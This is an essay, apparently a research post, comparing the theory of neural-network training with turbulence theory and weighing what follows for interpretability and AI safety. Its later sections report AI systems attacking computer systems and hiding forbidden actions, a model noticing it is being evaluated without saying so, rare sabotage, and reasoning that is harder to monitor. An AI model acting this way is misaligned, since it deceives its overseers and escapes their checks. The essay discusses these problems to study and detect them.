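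Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers have the network's formula (its architecture), the training examples, the loss and the update rule, and they can record every weight at every step. Imbue's announcement of the paper, *learning mechanics*, calls the process "in principle, completely legible". In one respect, the update rule is known even better than the Navier–Stokes equations, because those equations approximate the motion of molecules, whereas the computer follows the update rule almost exactly, departing from it mainly through rounding errors.

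So why is there no theory? Simon and colleagues answer that the central challenge is "complexity" and not "opacity". The weights affect one another, there are very many of them, and their motion is nonlinear. They propose the name "learning mechanics" for a physics-like theory of training, and offer five kinds of evidence that one is emerging:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If every layer of a network only multiplies its input by a matrix, for example, one can show that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first.
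- Networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinite width (the number of units in each layer).
- Some overall quantities obey simple laws. The loss falls as a power of the amount of data, for example.
- Researchers can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, and halving the number of steps, often leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged.
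- Different networks behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

They admit that understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. No one has a general solvable model of networks that are both deep and nonlinear. Nor can anyone say why some training rules work better than others, or what a theory of natural data would look like. How similar two networks appear depends on how one measures similarity. The paper's title is a forecast, and the evidence supports a collection of partial theories better than a single one.

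Simon and colleagues also explicitly compare training with turbulence. Solving for a turbulent flow is extremely hard, but researchers can use the Reynolds number to tell quickly whether a pipe flow will be turbulent and what happens if the pipe gets wider. Simon and colleagues hope for similar shortcuts in training. The comparisons that follow with the closure problem, Reynolds's averaging and the exponents ζ_p are based only on the form of the equations, and should not be attributed to the network researchers whose results they use.

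One difference is clear before any of these comparisons. If the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L, where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by γ. The loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = −|∇L|²

so it can only fall, and the weights can never return to an earlier state. A stirred fluid can stay turbulent forever, because the stirrer keeps supplying energy. Gradient flow has no such supply. Training becomes irregular over long periods only because the steps have a finite size or the batches are random.

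### An endless chain that width can cut

The equations for a network's outputs form an endless chain, much like the averaged Navier–Stokes equations. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derive it for a network trained on n examples, with half the average squared error as the loss. Let f_α be the output for example α and y_α the desired output. Gradient flow gives

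df_α/dt = −(1/n) Σ_β K₂(α,β)(f_β − y_β)

K₂(α,β) is the product ∇f_α·∇f_β, known as the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much correcting the output for example β also changes the output for example α. If K₂ were constant, the equation would be linear and easy to solve. But K₂ depends on the weights, so it changes too:

dK₂(α,β)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_δ K₃(α,β,δ)(f_δ − y_δ)

The equation for K₃ contains K₄, and so on without end. Each equation is exact but introduces a new unknown, as in the closure problem. The fluid's chain comes from averaging over many flows, whereas the network's chain describes a single training run and arises from tracking the outputs but not the weights.

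Unlike a turbulent fluid, a wide neural network has a small parameter, 1/m, where m is the network's width. In the usual mathematical setup, where signals are divided by √m at each layer, Huang and Yau prove that K_r is at most about m^(1−r/2), up to logarithmic factors. K₂ therefore stays about the same size as the network gets wider, while K₄ shrinks as 1/m and K₆ as 1/m².

A very small case shows this directly. Take a network with one training example and an output f = (a₁w₁ + … + a_m w_m)/√m, where the a's and w's are its weights. Gradient flow gives

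df/dt = −K₂(f − y)

dK₂/dt = −(4/m) f (f − y)

This network is so simple that the chain stops at the second line. If f starts at 0, K₂ starts at 2 and the desired output y is 1, then K₂ ends at 2√(1 + 1/m). This is a rise of 41 per cent when m = 1, 0.5 per cent when m = 100, and zero in an infinitely wide network.

For larger networks, Huang and Yau cut the chain by holding K_p fixed at its starting value. They prove that the resulting error shrinks with the network's width m as m^(−p/2), so widening the network or keeping more equations reduces it. The proof covers only a limited training time, which grows no faster than √m. For the cut to stay valid until training is finished, the width has to exceed roughly (n/λ)³, where n is the number of training examples and λ is small when some examples are hard to tell apart. With λ near 1 and only 1,000 examples, that would be a billion units per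 layer. Such bounds are often pessimistic, but real networks have layers thousands of units wide and train on far more than 1,000 examples.

The simplest cut holds K₂ itself fixed, but this also removes much of what makes networks useful. With K₂ fixed, the network's measure of similarity between examples is set before training begins. Its weights barely move, and its hidden layers respond to each image just as they did at the start, so it can't learn to detect new features. Researchers call this "lazy" training. Huang and Yau cite experiments in which convolutional networks, which are often used for images, did 5 to 6 per cent better than their infinitely wide, lazy counterparts. Keeping K₃ and K₄ restores some of the change during training, which is the purpose of the hierarchy. Dropping K₃ and all the later terms is a bit like dropping the quadratic term from the equation for a disturbance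 in a pipe, which makes the equation solvable but removes the turbulence.

The closest analogue of this truncation in fluid theory is Kraichnan's direct interaction approximation, which becomes exact as the number of randomly coupled copies of the fluid grows, much as the truncation does when the network gets wider. Anyone with enough computing power can build a wide network, but no real fluid consists of randomly coupled copies.

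Training doesn't have to be lazy at infinite width. Simon and colleagues describe another limit, in which one divides the final output by m instead of √m. The weights must then move much further to produce the same output, so the hidden layers learn features. One can describe this "rich" limit by following the distribution of units instead of each unit. Its equations are closed but nonlinear, and researchers have solved them only in special cases. This makes it more like the Euler equations, which also describe a limit and which nobody can solve for a turbulent flow.

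### An average that does close

Researchers have had more success with averages over time. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out the oscillations of gradient descent and obtains a closed equation with no fitted constants.

The oscillations come from steep valleys in the loss. In a valley with the shape L = ½Sx², one step of gradient descent with learning rate γ multiplies x by 1 − γS. If the curvature S is greater than 2/γ, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. A curvature of 210 makes the magnitude of x grow by 10 per cent per step, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

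Training usually doesn't fail at this point, though one would expect it to. The sharpness, which is the greatest curvature at the current weights, tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/γ. The weights then start to bounce between the walls of the valley, and the loss rises for a while. Then the sharpness drops back below 2/γ, the bouncing dies down, and the cycle repeats. This behaviour is called the edge of stability. In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an image network with a learning rate of 0.01 reached it after about 2,900 steps and stayed there.

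To see what brings the sharpness down, write the weights as θ = θ̄ + xu, where θ̄ is their average over a short time, u is the steepest direction and x is the displacement along it. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

Over time x averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of x² is not zero, and it leaves a force that pushes the weights towards lower sharpness:

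dθ̄/dt = −∇L − ½⟨x²⟩∇S

Reynolds's stresses survive averaging for the same reason. As in his equations, the average now depends on an unknown, here ⟨x²⟩. Cohen and colleagues determine it from the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/γ. Setting dS/dt = ∇S·dθ̄/dt to zero gives

⟨x²⟩ = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|²

The resulting smooth path is called a central flow. If gradient flow alone would lower the sharpness, the oscillations die out and the extra term becomes zero.

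The formula can be checked on a loss with two weights, L = ½ab² − a. Here the sharpness along b is a, and the update rule is

new b = (1 − γa)b

new a = a + γ(1 − ½b²)

While b is tiny, a rises steadily. Once a passes 2/γ, b grows, and when b² exceeds 2, a starts to fall. Over any full cycle that returns a to its starting value, b² must average exactly 2, which agrees with the formula. We can therefore find the average size of the oscillations without knowing their shape.

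In real networks several directions often oscillate at once. With three, the unknown becomes a set of six variances and covariances, as many as there are Reynolds stresses. Cohen and colleagues impose three conditions: no curvature may rise above 2/γ, only directions at that limit may oscillate, and no variance may be negative. Together these have a unique solution. (The last condition is similar to the one that the quasi-normal closure for turbulence broke when it produced negative energies.)

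"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" tested central flows on several kinds of network. The predicted path stayed close to the real weights over thousands of steps, while plain gradient flow drifted away. The predicted variances of the oscillations matched the measured ones even when the weights oscillated erratically along three directions. The theory also predicted the smoothed loss curve, including the extra loss that the oscillations cause. Eddy-viscosity models of turbulence are rarely this accurate outside the flows used to set their constants.

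The averaging works partly because the oscillations are fast compared with the rest of training and involve only a few directions. Turbulence has no such gap between fast and slow motion, and no known condition determines the Reynolds stresses the way the stability limit determines ⟨x²⟩.

The derivation of central flows is informal, and their predictions get worse at large learning rates, after sudden spikes, and with the type of loss commonly used for classification. The theory covers only training that uses every example at every step, while almost all large networks learn from random batches. It also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises in the first place. Engineers average the Navier–Stokes equations because a full simulation would take too much computation, but following the central flow takes more computation than running gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues use it to reason about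 gradient descent. They can show, for example, that the loss along the central flow never rises, although the actual loss often does.

### Rough landscapes

Some researchers have applied physicists' multifractal description of turbulence to the loss landscape, the surface one would get by plotting the loss against all the weights.

*Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reported that the loss landscape looks fractal early in training and that the weights later move into smoother regions. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, found that the landscape has structure at many scales. In a small network they could analyse, the different scales came from training data of different magnitudes.

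In *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, Ly and Gong (2025) built an artificial landscape with two weights and roughness that varies from place to place. Across a small distance r, the loss changes by about r^H, where H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and corresponds to the exponent h in the multifractal model of turbulence. Gradient descent on this landscape settled at the edge of stability over more than a tenfold range of learning rates, but not when H was the same everywhere. They also found that the weights tend to spend more time in smoother regions, which may help explain why trained networks work well on new data.

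This work doesn't show that training is turbulent. Ly and Gong mention turbulence only in a list of systems that others have described as multifractal. In a turbulent fluid, the cascade makes the moving velocity field rough. In their model, the rough landscape stays fixed while the weights move across it, and nothing passes from large scales to small ones. They also chose the values of H themselves, much as researchers have to fit the curve D(h) in the multifractal model of turbulence. The evidence from real networks consists of two-dimensional slices through spaces with millions of dimensions. These slices show a range of exponents, but Ly and Gong acknowledge that nobody has yet checked for multifractality in more dimensions.

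### Exponents measured and predicted

The most familiar regularities in training are neural scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computation used. Companies rely on these laws to plan expensive training runs. Simon and colleagues ask "Why does test loss decay as a power law" and what sets the exponent, and they answer, "We still do not know." The exponents are not simple fractions, so counting units or dimensions is unlikely to give them. The same is true of the measured exponents ζ_p in turbulence, which differ from Kolmogorov's p/3.

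Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for the amount of data from two properties of the text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learn to predict the next one. The first property is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them:

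strongest correlation ∝ n^(−β)

A text of P tokens gives an estimate of this correlation with a random error of about 1/√P. Correlations weaker than that are lost in the noise, so the greatest distance at which a model can learn anything useful is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a minimum as one sees more of the preceding text, and the part above the minimum falls as n^(−h). If a model makes good use of everything within the distance n*, the part of its loss above the minimum is

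excess loss ∝ (n*)^(−h) ∝ P^(−h/(2β))

| Text | h | β | Predicted exponent, h/(2β) | Effect of ten times more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | Excess loss falls by a factor of 1.5 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | Excess loss falls by a factor of 1.4 |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained language models of two standard designs from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainties over most of the range. The theory also implies that the learning curves for different context lengths fall on a single curve when suitably rescaled, and they nearly did. Widom found the same kind of collapse for magnets before Wilson could calculate the exponents.

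The agreement is impressive, but the prediction is not fully independent, because Cagnetta and colleagues got h from the losses of trained language models. Counting every possible context is impossible. Quite different types of model gave similar values of h, which suggests that it is a property of the text. For one design, the curves collapsed better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, which would put the TinyStories exponent between 0.23 and 0.27 instead of 0.185. The tests also reached back only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory doesn't cover the exponents for network size or computation.

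Kolmogorov argued for the 2/3 law without using the Navier–Stokes equations, and Cagnetta and colleagues similarly argue without using the gradient descent rule. They assume that a deep network quickly learns whatever stands out from the noise, but expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. A full derivation would therefore have to show from the training rule why depth matters. Cagnetta and colleagues have derived a relation between measured exponents, like the lognormal model's ζ₆ = 2 − μ. Their exponent also changes with the training text, while the spectrum of small eddies is nearly the same in a jet and a tidal channel.

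### The part with no equation

The equations for the path of the weights during training are known. The loss is defined by the training examples, so someone who has the examples, the starting weights and the order of the batches can compute every later weight. But people mostly want to know how well the network will do on examples it has never seen. That depends on the process that produced the data, such as people writing or cameras taking pictures, and nobody has an equation for that process.

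In the Navier–Stokes equations, the closest equivalent to training data is the outside force, together with the starting velocity and the shape of the container. These are usually simple, and researchers hope to explain turbulence without their details, since small eddies seem to depend little on how the fluid was stirred. A network, by contrast, is useful because what it learns depends on the details of its data. A comparable fluid would be one stirred by a force that exists only as a list of a trillion numbers, where we want to know how the flow reflects patterns in the list. We would know its equations in the sense that a computer could solve them, but a large part of the explanation would have to come from the list.

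A theory of neural network training can't ignore the data. Simon and colleagues cite a theorem that no learning method can do well on completely arbitrary data, so networks must be exploiting something that real data have in common. They accept the need for a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. Some common patterns are already known, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages and the similar spectra of many kinds of images and sounds.

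The data may also matter only through a few numbers. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the exponent depends on the text only through β and h, much as Kolmogorov's theory depends on the stirring only through ε. If this holds more widely, the missing equation is less of an obstacle than it seems. But two exponents can't determine which facts or skills a network learns, and for many purposes those matter more than its average loss.

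### Changing the system to suit the theory

Engineers can change a flow's speed, fluid or walls, but they cannot remove the transport term from its equation. People who build neural networks can change the equation that governs training, sometimes with a single setting. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment that trained a network 200 units wide to imitate one with three units. When they multiplied the wide network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. This second kind of training, called lazy, is therefore much easier to analyse, but lazy networks generally need more data to learn the same thing.

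With the scaling known as μP (maximal update parameterization), builders don't have to accept lazy training to get a simpler theory. The best learning rate for an ordinary network falls as the network gets wider, so a value that suits a small network may ruin a large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu wrote each such setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, for example

γ = γ₀ × m^c

and asked which powers give sensible training as m becomes infinite. Apart from cases where training explodes or nothing happens, they found only two kinds of limit. Features stay frozen in one and develop in the other, and μP is the choice of powers that lets them develop. The best γ₀ then hardly changes with width, so a company can find it on small, cheap networks and use it on a large one.

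This is like testing a small model of an aircraft at the right Reynolds number, but the justification is weaker. The flows round the model and the aircraft obey exactly the same equation, whereas two networks of different widths under μP only approach the same limit, and real networks are much narrower than the theory assumes. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory doesn't fully account for how well the method works in practice. The method's success depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as the width grows, which researchers have only begun to explain.

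Many theorists suppose that every practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and note that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. It would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they could not get any other way.

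## What does turbulence suggest about explaining neural networks?

Turbulence shows that people can know a system's governing rule, record everything it does and still have no theory of it. So being able to see every weight in a neural network doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand it. But turbulence is much weaker evidence about how long understanding will take, partly because a trained network is easier to study than an eddy in several ways. How long it takes matters for AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems causing serious harm, because companies keep building more capable networks without waiting for a theory.

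### The pessimistic inference

Physicists have had the Navier–Stokes equations for about two centuries and complete records of simulated turbulence since 1972, and they still can't derive the exponents ζ_p. Neural network researchers have had the equivalent of both from the start. A pessimist would infer that these advantages may not lead to a theory of networks either, or not soon enough to make AI safer.

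Researchers may have little time to explain neural networks before much more capable ones arrive. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected researchers to have a reliable way of diagnosing problems inside such systems within five to ten years. Even a delay of twenty years would be short compared with how long turbulence has gone unexplained.

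Researchers have explained how some small networks work. They trained one on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, and then worked out the method it had learned. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) mentions this success but warns that "fragments are not a theory". Nobody has a systematic account of how large networks form concepts or why some abilities appear abruptly. Turbulence research has similar fragments, such as the 4/5 law.

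As a forecast, the inference relies on a single case, which people remember because it stayed unsolved. Networks also differ from turbulence in ways that make them easier to explain. An eddy disappears in about the time it takes to turn over, while a network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so researchers can study the same mechanism repeatedly. Parts of a network can also have roles that people recognise, whereas nobody expects an eddy to represent anything. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of Anthropic's models activated an internal pattern for Texas and then one for Austin.

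People can also rebuild a network to make it easier to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an image network that researchers had studied for years. They could interpret almost none of the neurons (individual units) in its last layer. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer.

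One difference favours the pessimists. The theory that Simon and colleagues hope for would mostly predict averages and other coarse statistics, and they accept that it would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Even if they succeed completely, they may still not know whether a particular network will deceive its users.

### How aircraft fly safely without the theory

Perhaps nobody needs a theory. Airliners fly through turbulence every day without one, and Beroz told Kovac that when engineers work on drag and lift, "it's always done experimentally".

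Aircraft designers begin with closures whose constants come from measurements, then test scale models in wind tunnels. An ordinary tunnel can't reach the Reynolds number of a full-sized airliner, so a few tunnels use compressed nitrogen at about −160 °C, which has a much lower kinematic viscosity than ordinary air. Test pilots then fly the real aircraft.

Engineers also leave a margin for what they don't know. American rules require the structure of a large aircraft to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Manufacturers test this by bending a complete wing. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times that maximum, and Airbus had to strengthen it.

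The same rules describe the turbulence that an aircraft must survive. One required calculation uses a spectrum named after von Kármán,

Φ(Ω) ∝ [1 + (8/3)(1.339ΩL)²] / [1 + (1.339ΩL)²]^(11/6)

where Ω is the wavenumber and L is 2,500 feet. For short waves, the top of the fraction grows as Ω² and the bottom as Ω^(11/3), so the spectrum falls as Ω^(−5/3), which is Kolmogorov's law. Engineers therefore do use part of a theory of turbulence, although the strength of the gusts comes from flight records. They also rely on the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, which justify tests on scale models at the right Reynolds number (and, at airliner speeds, the right fraction of the speed of sound).

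This approach is slow and expensive. Beroz estimates that physical tests can take about five years of a new airliner's development, while AI companies release new models every few months.

The history of steam engines gives mixed support to the claim that safety needs theory. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes a steamboat boiler explosion that killed ten people at Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, along with safety valves and pressure tests. Physicists developed thermodynamics only decades later. Hoogland concludes that engineers eventually needed the science, but the committee gave sensible advice without it. Nuclear reactors are a better example of safety depending on theory. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody could run a modern reactor safely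 without nuclear physics and thermodynamics.

### When the danger is rare

Wind tunnels are good at measuring averages such as drag, but people who worry about AI often worry about rare, specific events, such as a model sabotaging a task once in a million attempts.

Tests alone give surprisingly weak guarantees against rare events. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is about e^(−pn), which drops below 5 per cent when pn reaches 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that

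p < 3/n

A model that passed a million tests without failing could still fail up to three times per million uses. If people used it a billion times a day, that would be up to 3,000 failures a day.

Aircraft engineers have the same problem. They aim for less than about one catastrophic failure from any single cause in a billion flying hours. Confirming this by flying would take 3 billion hours, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft, so they combine systems that fail independently. If each of two systems has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. Copies of one neural network don't offer this protection, because an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

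The frequency of rare gusts is also easier to estimate than that of rare neural network behaviour. A violent gust is a stronger version of a common one, so engineers can extrapolate from records of weaker gusts. Sabotage by a neural network may not be a stronger version of anything in its ordinary answers, in which case its frequency couldn't be estimated this way.

A language model may also pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently than it would in use, whereas air flows over a wing according to the same equations in a wind tunnel and in the sky. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Amodei compares looking for deceit through outward behaviour with asking people whether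 they are terrorists, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable.

Even a model that doesn't change its behaviour when tested can surprise its builders. Two networks can give the same answers on all the training data by different internal methods, then behave differently on new inputs. This is the main reason Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think tests can't replace an understanding of how a network works internally.

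### What to study instead of everything

If a complete theory is out of reach for now, researchers have to choose which part of the system to understand. Some AI safety researchers doubt that studying the fine detail will ever allow useful predictions, because they think advanced AI systems will be computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for systems whose behaviour nobody can work out faster than by running them. On this view, only coarse models can predict what an AI system will do in new conditions, and only to a limited extent.

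Turbulence supports part of this. Nobody has a shortcut for predicting every eddy, but Kolmogorov found one for the spectrum, so a system can be irreducible in detail and still have simple regularities. Running a network on one question also takes much less computation than simulating the air around a lorry. The harder problem is that nobody can run the network on every question, or know in advance what situations it will be used in.

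Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott also want researchers to start from high-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast weather without tracing molecules. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that nobody can compress a terabyte of weights into a paragraph without losing most of what matters. They prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that are associated with a trait such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

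Meteorologists can ignore molecules because molecular motion takes place at far smaller scales than the wind, which the weather comparison leaves out. Turbulent eddies have no such gap between scales, and nobody yet knows whether neural networks do. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that short explanations lose the unusual cases where risks often arise. That is a good objection to simple accounts of circuits, but it applies equally to a single measure of honesty.

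Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues would study how training data shapes the structure inside a network. Hoogland notes that one architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar internal representations. Their approach uses singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In its basic formula, a solution with average loss ℓ and complexity λ has a cost, after n training examples, of about

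nℓ + λ ln n

and learning favours the solution with the lower cost. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a crude shortcut, but a complexity 10 higher. The shortcut wins as long as 0.001n is less than 10 ln n, which is true up to about 117,000 examples. A network could thus learn the wrong rule even though the data, in the long run, favour the right one.

The formula applies to an idealised learner that takes into account every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. In one experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small networks similar to language models first approached a simple general solution and then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training examples, as the formula suggests. But λ also depends on the unknown process that produced the data.

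In his essay, Amodei argues for studying mechanisms in detail, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the tool behind this result, the sparse autoencoder, did worse than a simple baseline when researchers at Google DeepMind used it to detect harmful requests.

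Cammarata's recent results are the best evidence for the detailed approach, and they don't depend on sparse autoencoders. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Roughly 90 per cent of the responses had one main function and another 7 per cent had two related ones, leaving 2 to 4 per cent unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it examined. Much of what had looked like random mixing now seems to be ordinary growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself".

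Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) found the work well thought through but noted that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to AI companies' unpublished architectures. A list of what each neuron responds to also doesn't yet explain what the network does, just as the velocity at every point of a flow doesn't explain its spectrum. Still, Cammarata's work contradicts the claim that networks are too tangled for anyone to read.

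### Two laboratories change their priorities

Interpretability teams at two companies have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had made a similar change. It had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

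Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

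Anthropic's newer tools translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the words must carry much of the information in the numbers. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers check important findings by other methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

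The two announcements are weak evidence that a fuller understanding is impossible. Both teams had tried for years to reach one, which fits the pessimistic inference, but a team that needs results within 18 months would set aside a ten-year project even if it expected the project to succeed.

### What changes when AI does the research

Past delays are a poor guide to how long it will take to explain neural networks if AI does much of the research. Whether smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down had been an open question for about ninety years when OpenAI's agents settled the forced case in 88 hours. The question suited them unusually well because it was stated exactly and a computer could check the answer.

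Some questions about turbulence have the same form. For example, one could ask for a proof that the dissipation rate of a randomly stirred fluid stays above a fixed level as the viscosity falls, or that ζ₂ lies between 0.70 and 0.74. AI agents might settle such questions quickly, but people might still not understand turbulence, because a correct proof can be too long for anyone to follow. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to shorten its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which is about 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page. Still, the shortening suggests that AI can also help make proofs easier to understand.

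Automated research can also aim for readable results from the start. *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model* (2026) describes a program that searches for a closure for two-dimensional turbulence, written as explicit equations. People choose the variables and the symmetries, and the program finds equations that fit data from direct simulations. Researchers can read these equations and test them on a new flow. But the equations are fitted to data, so someone would still have to derive them from the Navier–Stokes equations.

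"Explain this network" is harder to turn into a checkable question. Proving that a network never deceives anyone would first require an exact definition of deception. Simon and colleagues suggest trying the much easier task of writing a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph. People use neural networks largely because nobody can write such formulas.

Researchers can make parts of the question checkable by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In such tests, AI agents with the tools of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the flawed model's training data. Researchers can score these tests objectively because they know what they planted. Flaws that arise on their own may be harder to find, and researchers have no known answer to check the results against.

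Faster research could also leave the gap as wide as before. Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI, and AI can speed up both. Agents that explain this year's models may also help build next year's, which could work differently. If the agents might be untrustworthy, people also need ways to check their explanations. Precise claims are the easiest to check. For example, if an agent reports that a certain group of neurons causes a behaviour, a researcher can switch those neurons off and see whether the behaviour stops.
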